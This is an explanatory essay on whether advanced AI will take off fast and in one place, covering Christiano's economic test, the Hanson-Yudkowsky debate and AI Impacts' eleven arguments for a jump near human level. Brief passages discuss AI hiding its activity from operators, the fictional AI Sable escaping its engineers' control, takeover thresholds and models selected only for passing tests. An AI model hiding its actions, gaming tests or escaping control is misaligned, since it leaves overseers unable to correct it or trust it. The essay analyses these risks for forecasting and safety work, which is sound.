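# Will advanced AI take off fast and in one place? The arguments and how to test them

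## What a local, fast takeoff would be, and who expects one

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last, how smooth it will be, and how many companies or countries will go through it at the same time. Some expect a single project to go from an unremarkable system to an overwhelmingly capable one within weeks or months, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Others expect AI around the world to improve more or less together over years or decades, visibly changing the economy as it does. Many people hold views in between, and a fair amount of the disagreement has come from using the same words for different things.

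### Three separate claims

A takeoff is fast if it is short in calendar time, and local if one project, firm or system pulls far ahead of everyone else. People who use the phrase "local, fast takeoff" often also have in mind a discontinuity, in which a single advance lifts some measure of progress well above its past trend.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose ten companies in four countries reach human-level AI within a few weeks of each other, and each uses its systems for its own research. Every month's improvement is slightly bigger than the last, the companies copy each other constantly, and eight months later all ten have systems far more capable than any human. That takeoff is fast, but no company pulls ahead and no single improvement breaks the trend.

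A slow takeoff that everyone shares can include a large discontinuity. Suppose takeoff lasts forty years, and in the fifteenth year a university group publishes a training method that immediately yields as much progress as twelve years at the old rate. Everyone adopts it by the summer, and progress then returns to its old pace.

A takeoff could be local without being fast. Suppose a national laboratory starts level with its rivals and improves by 20% a year, on any chosen scale of capability, while they improve by 10%. After thirty years it would be almost fourteen times as capable as they are, though nobody would have noticed a jump in any month.

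The two claims are related. A six-month lead matters little if takeoff lasts forty years, but if takeoff lasts six months, the leader finishes as the runner-up starts. People disagree about how closely the claims are linked. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts wrote that a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead big enough to let one party dominate the rest, arguably requires a large discontinuity, or jump in progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across the board.) Katja Grace (2018), also of AI Impacts, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that someone could take over the world without a jump in anything, though she thought that less likely. The example of the laboratory with the compounding lead suggests she was right not to rule it out.

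People who say "hard takeoff" also often leave it unclear whether they mean a sudden jump *to* AGI or a sudden jump *from* it. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry on AI takeoff, credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with naming the first kind, in which mostly inconsequential systems abruptly give way to an extremely capable one. The second kind is an "explosive aftermath". The difference matters because AI could reach human level suddenly and then improve slowly for a long time.

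The speed and concentration of a takeoff affect what people should prepare for. If one project is going to pull far ahead, much depends on its security, its intentions and who can overrule it. Rules and agreements that cover every project become more useful if many are going to advance together. Calendar speed determines how much preparation can wait. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a rapid acceleration would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, so the preparation has to come first. Discontinuities affect how much warning there is, and AI Impacts said the importance of planning for a single decisive "deployment" event depends on how likely a large discontinuity is. A gradual takeoff could also go badly. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* raises the prospect of mass unemployment and political unrest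 while AI is still only approaching human level, which would wreck any long-range plan that assumed stable institutions.

### Measures of speed

The most obvious way to measure takeoff speed is in calendar time, but even then writers define "fast" and "slow" differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing on what different speeds imply for action today, count months, weeks or days as fast, and years or decades as slow. Takeoffs of three months and two years are therefore both moderate by Bostrom's definition, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow.

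The length of a takeoff also depends on the chosen start and end points. Cotton-Barratt and Ord start at near human-level AI and offer two possible endpoints: AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Those could be years apart, since factories and legal systems take time to change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses capability milestones, including the "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding may be fully automated well before AI matches people at everything else, so measuring from that milestone can give a longer takeoff for the same course of events.

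AI Impacts instead measures the size of a jump. The group extends the past trend of some metric, finds how far one advance rises above it, and calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. For example, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at previous rates. AI Impacts acknowledges that choosing how to extend the trend takes judgment. The measure also fails when a metric starts at zero. The first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, which is uninformative, so AI Impacts handles those cases separately. Because jumps are expressed in years, their size can be mistaken for a duration, but a jump of "ten years of progress" doesn't show how long takeoff would last.

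Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed an economic test in 2018. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, the test would be trivial, because any four years containing a one-year doubling would normally show a doubling too. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of roughly 3%.

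If annual growth runs 10%, 17%, 25%, 35%, 60% and then 100%, output more than doubles over the first four years, so Christiano would call the takeoff slow under his definition. If growth runs 3%, 3%, 3%, 5% and then 150%, the economy grows by only 15% in the four years before the jump, and he would call the takeoff fast. Even the slow path takes the world from ordinary boom-time growth to annual doubling in five years.

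The test is useful because people who disagree can bet on it. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was glad to bet that no four-year doubling will precede the first one-year doubling, if rebuilding the solar system in a few days counts as the one-year doubling. But he disliked the test's underlying picture of growth rising to thousands of per cent. In his central scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks world output tends to stay on its track because regulation and bureaucracy limit what the technology can do until an AI can bypass them.

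Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objects more generally to using economic output as a measure of takeoff. He argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI capabilities drive both growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction that used it to plan strategy. Kokotajlo also points to European empires, which had taken most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before world growth had clearly picked up. This example is weakened by population estimates suggesting that Britain's growth had already sped up by then, so figures for the leading country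 would have given earlier warning than figures for the world.

He would rather judge speed by conditions shortly before the point of no return: whether smaller failures come first, whether the leading systems differ from each other, whether people are alarmed, whether many projects share in the progress, and how strange the world has already become. This measure is closer to what planners care about, but it makes locality part of the definition of speed, so anyone using it can no longer ask whether a fast takeoff is likely to be local.

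*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a simpler problem: AI could advance steadily and still fail Christiano's test, because a small sector barely affects total output until it has grown large. If AI makes up one five-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%, world growth is about 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, 20% in the third and 142% in the fourth. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

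"Slow takeoff" can also mislead people about timing. A listener who concludes from it that there is plenty of time has probably misunderstood the speaker. Christiano's slow takeoff is one in which weaker systems transform the world before superintelligence arrives, so for any given arrival date it means *larger* effects *sooner*. Yudkowsky thought this framing disingenuous. He replied that the arrival date isn't fixed, and that people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the big effects later, counting from today. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, was closer to Christiano's view in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. If useful AI appears early, people apply it to building more AI, which should bring the later stages forward. In an abrupt takeoff, AI does little for AI research until near the end. Raemon held this only as a weak expectation,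 and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements for "slow" and "fast".

### The dispute since 1965

The idea behind AI takeoff is older than the term. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky later quoted this passage at the start of a technical report. It gives no timescale and leaves open whether one group or many would own the machines.

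Those questions became prominent in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated them in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which begins with an imaginary company, UberTool. The company plans to improve its own tools in private, use the better tools to improve them further, and emerge able to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make an investor believe such a plan, and why a small team of self-improving AIs should be any more credible. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was different in kind. He also complained that Hanson should have titled one post "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

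In February 2018, Christiano and AI Impacts each published a survey of the arguments at nearly the same time and, according to Grace, with basically the same idea. Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow by his economic test, because a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI would be easier to build, would come first, and would have nearly as great an effect. AI Impacts considered only discontinuity. They had seen no argument that convinced them a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but they considered the question open.

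Since then, forecasters have come to expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published by the news outlet Nextgov/FCW, reports on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, even Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause.

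That is not necessarily a change of sides. In 2018 Christiano claimed that weaker AI would transform the economy first, but he never claimed that the last stretch would be slow. A forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 also leaves open whether one company will have them or five.

### AI Impacts' puzzle

When Grace published the 2018 list, she called the debate disappointing, with few minds changed and much of the evidence in private conversations. She found none of the listed arguments very compelling, but because many people who had thought about the subject gave local takeoff a substantial probability, she wrote, "I am probably missing things". Christiano had a similar suspicion about his own survey.

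About six weeks later, in April, the group turned this into a research task in AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018). They observe that the opinions of well-informed thinkers seem to differ from what the known arguments would lead one to expect, and infer that some important considerations are missing, meaning arguments or evidence that should raise or lower the probability of a local, fast takeoff. They invite anyone who finds such a takeoff likely to check whether their reasons are on the list, or to interview someone with a strong position about what persuades them. They ask anyone who finds a missing argument or counterargument to write a short page explaining it.

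The inference is reasonable but not certain. The list might contain the right arguments in weak versions. AI Impacts concedes this possibility for at least one entry, where it suspects it has missed a stronger version that others find compelling. Informed opinion might also be wrong. People who spend years on AI takeoff are disproportionately people who were already drawn to the idea, and they read and talk to one another, so agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than fifty independent judgments would be.

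The task also concerns local, fast takeoff, but it links to a list of arguments about discontinuity, which is distinct from both locality and speed. All eleven arguments are reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI. The one that bears most directly on speed is the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. A reason to expect local or fast takeoff can therefore be missing from the list without being new. For example, someone might expect one company to keep its best methods secret and draw further ahead of its rivals each year. None of the eleven arguments covers this, but Hanson made the point in 2008, when he included how much information leaks between competitors among the factors that decide how far the best one outruns the rest.

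## Arguments for and against a sudden jump near human level

AI Impacts gave its eleven arguments short names: hominid variation, brain scaling, intelligence explosion, one algorithm, deployment scaling, train versus test, starting high, awesome AlphaZero, uneven skills, payoff thresholds and human-competition threshold. Hominid variation and brain scaling draw on human evolution, and the intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The other eight concern how people discover, build, copy and sell a technology, and several of them could also apply to earlier technologies such as the steam engine.

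AI Impacts had verified only about five cases, in any technology, of a single advance worth more than ten years of earlier progress when it compiled its list, though it knew of several other likely ones. An argument for a sudden jump in AI that applies equally well to steam engines therefore implies many jumps that never happened. To show that a jump is more likely in AI than in other fields, an argument has to rest on something that AI has and steam engines lack.

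### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

Many of the replies to these arguments rest on a general case for gradual change that Christiano made in 2018. He argued that before anyone could build an AI powerful enough to transform the world, someone could build a slightly worse one, perhaps slower or less reliable, because it would be easier. Someone would also want to build it, because it would be nearly as useful. The same reasoning applies to the worse system, and repeating it gives a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, with no jump.

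Christiano also put the point in terms of money. If a project can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, since that project would have had six months of enormous profits. A government that wanted a military advantage would have had a similar reason to go early.

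This requires more than the truism that prototypes come before products. The worse version has to come months or years earlier, since a predecessor that existed for only a few hours would change nothing. It also has to deliver most of the benefit, and somebody with money has to recognise its value. Christiano thinks the historical record supports him, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception, but he is less certain than his role in the debate suggests. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

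### One missing insight

The "one algorithm" argument holds that intelligence may be conceptually simple. People tend to discover simple things in a few steps, perhaps one, and if the thing is also very valuable, each step should be big. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. Playing Go may require most of the mental moves that people need for a great deal of other intellectual work. And deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, may already be the algorithm, needing only more hardware and some adjustment.

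If nobody has found the algorithm for intelligence yet, its discovery could cause a jump. If deep learning is that algorithm, the remaining step is to gather enough hardware, which normally happens gradually. In either case, AI Impacts objects that society has invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, along with evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps and that earlier searches missed those jumps.

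In early 2018 the idea that deep learning was enough was mostly a guess, but it now has much better support. Companies train a large network to predict text, train it further on tasks and feedback, and get one system that can write software, translate and do mathematics. But this supports the version of the argument in which no jump follows, because these systems improved over years as companies spent more on computing. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of them, in 2017.

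Progress in training methods seems to have come mostly from a few ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated how much computing various innovations save when training a language model. Under its assumptions about how results extend to larger models, two changes account for 88% of the gain at 2023 levels of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. The other is a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text. On this scale, if all the improvements together cut the computing needed 10,000-fold, these two would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else for a factor of about 3.

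Both savings are modest in small training runs and large in big ones. So the benefit of the transformer arrived over years, as budgets rose. A similar discovery today could bring its benefit more abruptly. Suppose a new method gives a twofold saving in computing in a small run, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. If a field's largest runs are small, it gets the twofold saving first and reaches 32-fold over the years it takes budgets to rise 10,000-fold. A field that already has those budgets gets the 32-fold saving as soon as someone risks a full-size run.

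In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", an algorithm that researchers haven't found yet. He thinks large language models lack it and companies are making up for that with huge amounts of computing and engineering. Once someone has a version that does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and thirty more person-years of research. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He guesses that training such a system would need about one gaming graphics card. On this view, the takeoff would probably be sharp and local even if the AI never improved itself.

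Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, but part of his argument is about what happens after the discovery. He says economists expect people to do a lot of work adapting AI to each industry, while researchers who focus on language models expect AI to do the adapting. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do this work, because a sufficiently general learner can pick up industrial design or the controls of a new robot by trying, as people do. If he is right, one of the usual reasons a technology takes decades to have its full effect would not apply to AI.

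Christiano would reply that someone would already have found anything so simple and valuable. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare. His examples are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but only the chain reaction led to anything like the jump he expects. Far more people are also looking for better AI than ever looked for a better suitcase.

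He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that its proof could still be simple, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. The core of intelligence could likewise be simple but hard to find. He expects language models to help with the search only in the way that Google and other research tools do.

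Of the eight arguments, sceptics should take the one-algorithm argument most seriously, because a missing insight could produce a jump by itself.

The argument now depends on language models being the wrong kind of system. Byrnes says he believes this but doesn't argue for it in the essay. He expects the answer to become clear quite soon.

A related argument is that AGI might "start high". The first aeroplane flew badly, but its width started at 40 feet rather than growing from almost nothing. If an unimportant measure can start at a large value, perhaps an important one can too, and something as novel as AGI might introduce many new measures. AI Impacts replies that an important measure nearly always has a broader one behind it. An AI with a new trait that could revolutionise the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving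 for a long time. The rarity of jumps in broad measures is therefore still evidence against such a jump. A counterexample would strengthen the argument, as would evidence that valuable technologies often start high, or a better reason to expect AGI in particular to do so.

One proposed reason for a sudden jump is that there may be no version of AGI that works but works poorly, much as half a word processor is no use to a typist. Language models have weakened this argument, because early ones were general but bad. They would attempt almost any written task and fail at most of them. In 2021 Yudkowsky called the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "weirdly shallow". The argument still holds if deep generality is something separate that arrives all at once, but it is then the same as the one-algorithm argument.

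Unlike the other entries, which are mechanisms for a jump, AlphaZero is a possible example of one. DeepMind's program taught itself Go, chess and shogi. AI Impacts had heard people call it a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play several games, but hadn't checked whether it was. It said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Such a case would also suggest that the popular expectation of a jump had some basis, even if nobody had put it into words.

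Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky said that it added few ideas to earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano estimated that the jump equaled a few years of progress and attributed it to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He expected fewer such jumps once investment in AI reached the trillions. His explanation is plausible, and it implies that AlphaGo is a poor guide to the most heavily funded parts of AI, though it may still be a good guide to the neglected parts. As Yudkowsky noted, many companies were investing in better software at the time, but no other team of about fifteen people with a corporation's chips was building a system like AlphaGo.

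### Copies and spare computing power

Building the first AGI may take an enormous research effort, but copying it takes almost none. According to the deployment-scaling argument, a huge number of AGIs could therefore exist shortly after the first, and the total amount of intelligence in the world would jump.

AI Impacts thinks this argument rests on a confusion. Nearly every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one, so the improvement is small. The same holds for AI companies that already run many copies of their models. If the old model does 80 units of useful work per chip and the new one does 100, the company gains 25% whether it has one chip or a million. The argument works only if something else has already made the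 new system much better than the old one.

Fast copying can't create a jump, but it can amplify one by removing the delay in installing each new AI. If installation took engineers ten years, even a huge advance in the laboratory would reach the economy gradually.

The "train versus test" argument adds a claim about hardware. Searching for a good AI design takes more computing than training one system, which takes far more than running it. Once the search succeeds, there should therefore be plenty of hardware to train the system and then run a vast number of copies. If the final training run occupies 20,000 chips for three months and a finished copy needs two chips, the same hardware can run 10,000 copies on the day training ends. But that hardware could have been running copies of the previous model the day before training began. AI Impacts concluded that this argument also depends on a separate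 surprise, either that the search finds a design much better than usual or that the first AGI is already very powerful compared with other ways of doing the same work.

The entry on this argument says it may have missed a stronger version, and Byrnes may have supplied one. If a new algorithm needs very little computing, the chips that exist when it is discovered could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. That would be a far larger shock than the same discovery in a world with few chips. The algorithm still causes the jump, but the stock of chips determines how large the effects are.

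### Thresholds in what people care about

Smooth technical progress can have sudden consequences. Boats may get a little better every year, but one year a boat can reach the next island for the first time. The payoff-threshold argument is that economic value, or the ability to take over the world, may depend on AI capability in the same way.

AI Impacts answers with an example in which a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, but extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. Guns in the example currently reach 100 metres per second. Manufacturers wouldn't wait for a 500-metre-per-second gun to become cheap. They would make one as soon as it cost a little less than a hundred times as much as an ordinary gun.

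Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth $100, while a fast one is worth $10,000. The cost of making a fast gun halves every year.

| Year | Cost of making a fast gun | Speed of the best gun worth making | Value per dollar of that gun |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $36,000 | 100 m/s | 1.0 |
| 2 | $18,000 | 100 m/s | 1.0 |
| 3 | $9,000 | 500 m/s | 1.1 |
| 4 | $4,500 | 500 m/s | 2.2 |

In the third year speed jumps fivefold, but value for money rises by only about a tenth, because the much better gun also has a much higher price. So a threshold in usefulness can cause a jump in a technical measure, while competition to reach the threshold smooths out the measure that buyers care about. AI Impacts says that this is theory and that it doesn't know how well history supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were a jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in destruction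 per dollar.

The example assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold and can cross it by spending more. If someone discovers in the third year that a $50 modification is enough, a gun worth $10,000 costs $150, and value for money jumps almost 67-fold. Value for money may also be the wrong measure. A person facing a gun cares how fast the bullet is, not what the gun cost, and a government facing an AI that could overpower it would likewise care what the AI can do, not what it cost. So the reply is stronger against a sudden jump in the economy than against a sudden change in who holds power.

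Even if jumps in value were common, AI Impacts would find the argument only mildly stronger, because nothing in it is specific to AI. The human-competition threshold is meant to supply an AI-specific reason. Human-level ability could matter because the economy relies on human workers, even if no level of intelligence is special in nature. If a translation program costs as much as a human translator, customers will ignore it when it is slightly worse and all switch when it is slightly better, so a tiny improvement could change its value enormously.

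But translators vary in skill and texts vary in difficulty, so a program would probably take over simple manuals from mediocre translators long before it took over poetry from the best ones. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability proved to be very narrow in some dimension of thought that matters everywhere. *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates such a narrow range with a scale on which chimps score 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. A computer that gains two points a year takes fifteen years to get from chimp to village idiot and then only five to reach Einstein. It improves at a steady rate, but the number of people it can outdo rises sharply in those last five years. The scores are made up, so they don't show that the human range is narrow. A single scale also suits current AI badly, because the same system can be far better than most people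 at one task and worse than them at another.

The uneven-skills argument starts from that unevenness. To replace a person completely, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be much better than a person at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they take over. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so navigation won't suddenly improve when the computer starts driving.

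Current AI fits the premise well, but people already use its strengths alongside their own. Some strengths are hard to combine with human work, though, and AI Impacts mentions speed as one. If an AI writes a piece of software in one minute and a person then spends 59 minutes checking it, they finish one piece an hour. If the check falls to 29 minutes, they finish two, and if it falls to nine, they finish six. Without any check, the AI finishes sixty. A company that kept a nine-minute check until it trusted the AI completely would therefore see a tenfold jump. Christiano instead expected the human contribution to dwindle until removing it made little difference, which would make the last step gradual as well. AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps elsewhere, or if there were a reason to expect them from AGI that working alongside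 people would not largely remove.

### Which premise Yudkowsky denied

In his 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky didn't dispute that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first. The first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, became critical when its chain reaction could sustain itself. He wrote that there had certainly been an almost critical pile one hour earlier. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed.

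He denied that the slightly worse version is nearly as useful. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas might not do 95% of the work. He could think of no currency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His pile example also addresses timing, because a predecessor that exists for an hour gives nobody time to profit from it.

Another reply was that an AI's behaviour could change completely after only a slight improvement in its ability to hide what it was doing. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity would expect people to catch it, and so would behave well, but one that could hide everything might misbehave. The change comes from a threshold in the AI's payoff from misbehaving, which market competition does nothing to smooth. The argument assumes that the AI already wants something its operators would forbid.

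Yudkowsky also questioned whether investors would find the right approach in time. Christiano's argument assumes that no group will spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought that in technology, large sums often go into a field in general while very little goes into the part that turns out to matter. The gun example also fails if crossing the threshold would cost little but nobody has noticed how to do it.

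Yudkowsky's two physical examples support his case less than they seem to. The Wrights' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, and the Chicago pile first ran at about half a watt. Each crossed a real threshold, but it took years of further work to produce anything that changed the world, which is much closer to what Christiano expects. Yudkowsky answered that an AI project with an exciting result could quickly put a hundred times more computing into it, an option that aeroplane builders did not have.

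Christiano agreed that individual AI projects often go from useless to useful in one step. He thought the best system in a competitive field rarely makes such a jump, because its builders have already made the easy improvements. He argued that if an obscure prototype could suddenly end the world, other products should suddenly start earning $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky didn't expect that, partly because he thought regulation would hold the products back. The two struggled to find something they predicted differently that would happen before the end of the world, though they later agreed on a bet about a mathematics competition.

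Part of the difficulty was choosing how to measure progress. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The two sides also argued about a real case, the GPT language models. These had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict a standard collection of text, but the writer Gwern pointed out that nobody could have inferred from that score what GPT-3 would be able to do. Christiano accepted other measures, such as money earned or jobs done, and predicted gradual change in those too. Steady improvement in text prediction is therefore weak evidence for his view, and steady growth in earnings would be better evidence.

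They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated gradual change as the default and then showed only that each argument against it might fail. Someone could write the same kind of essay with a jump as the default. Alexander sided with Christiano. He argued that a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gentle slope and met three cliffs needs a particular reason to expect the biggest cliff yet in the next mile. That seems right, given how rare jumps are, but it is less decisive for someone who thinks Byrnes has given such a reason.

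The argument continued in 2025 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book's fictional scenario, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight, and it works out how to escape their control. In a discussion on LessWrong, Clara Collier argued that the book's case needs a radical discontinuity between Sable and earlier systems, because otherwise people could have learned from those systems how to contain it. Another participant replied that Sable's thoughts were not new, and that it had only become capable enough for its plan to work. The participant added that this has to happen at some point in any gradual story that ends in a takeover.

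Collier doubted that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Success also depends on how people and other AIs respond, and perhaps on laboratory experiments that take a long time however clever the experimenter is. If she is right, an attacker's gradual improvement causes a sudden change only if the defenders fail to keep up. Under gradual progress, the defenders would have AI almost as good as the attacker's. But Yudkowsky's objection would apply to them too, because a defence that is almost good enough may be of little use.

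## What human evolution and the history of technology show

Two entries on AI Impacts' list, hominid variation and brain scaling, draw on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and they are still similar animals. But humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on humans.

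### From apes to humans

According to the hominid-variation argument, a fairly small biological change brought an enormous gain in power. Evolution seems to have hit a steep rise in returns somewhere near human-level intelligence, so AI researchers may hit one too. This could happen even if intelligence itself rose only slightly, because a slightly cleverer animal might be able to do far more.

The brain-scaling argument is that brain size may be the cause. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and if size is the main difference, adding hardware to an AI might also bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts notes that brain size appears to correlate with intelligence among people, and that differences within the human range seem to matter a great deal for some work, such as devising new theories in physics. Computers can also vary in size far more than brains can.

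AI Impacts objects that companies wouldn't leave such a cheap improvement until last. If extra chips bring outsized gains, companies will already be using enormous numbers of them by the time their systems approach human level. A jump would require something that suddenly made extra hardware more useful. A new algorithm could do that, but then the argument is about the algorithm. AI companies have since spent years raising their training budgets, which fits this objection.

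Christiano replied to the hominid argument in 2018 that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans excel at. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science or at designing tools, so those abilities may have been so neglected that a simple change could improve them greatly. Evolution also doesn't select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from passing on knowledge than their group does. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise steadily. AI Impacts argues that this implies someone who had bred apes for human-like success could have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat worse at everything.

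Humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and shared culture. Our species had brains about the size of today's for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built a city. If humans can do more than apes mostly because human groups accumulate knowledge and ape groups don't, the difference is weak evidence about what a more intelligent individual could do.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a related point in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* In most species, each animal learns a lot during its life, but all of it is lost when the animal dies, and only slight changes in the species' genes carry over. Humans escaped this bottleneck by teaching each other. AI developers never faced it in the same form, because they can keep a trained network along with its data and code. Some of the bottleneck may remain, though. If a model works out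 something useful while helping one customer, the copies helping other customers don't learn it unless the developer saves the result and passes it on.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He asked why other animals have so little culture. Christiano's reply requires that culture would have helped chimpanzees but evolution didn't select for it. Ngo gave this a 45% chance of being the main explanation. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't much use to an animal until it is fairly intelligent and sociable, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a less intelligent and sociable animal to acquire.

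If culture only becomes useful late, human progress might have been abrupt even if evolution had selected for culture from the start. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first bad copy is, on average, the tenth. At 95% it is the twentieth, and at 99% the hundredth. Steady improvement in learning would therefore make culture more useful at an increasing rate, and the same could happen with an AI that learns from other AIs.

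Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid evolution's oversights. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field dismissed neural networks, which now dominate it. Developers also choose a network's training goal without designing the network in detail, so they may select for something only loosely related to what they want. Ngo gave a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. But he shifted only slightly towards expecting very fast takeoff, because he was answering a rebuttal and had left out most other considerations.

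A commenter replied that what developers select for matters more than how skilled they are at selecting. Even developers as blind as evolution would get steady gains in usefulness if they always kept the more useful system. This is a good answer to the complaint that developers miss things, but a weaker one to the complaint about training goals. A company that rewards models for passing tests is selecting for passing tests, and an ability the tests don't cover could still change abruptly.

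To settle the matter, AI Impacts would want to know which mental abilities individual humans have to a radically greater degree than apes, and whether evolution was selecting for those abilities, even indirectly. It would also want to know how much of human success comes from sharing innovations, and how closely brain size tracks particular skills. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress in this experiment than in human history, while Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree.

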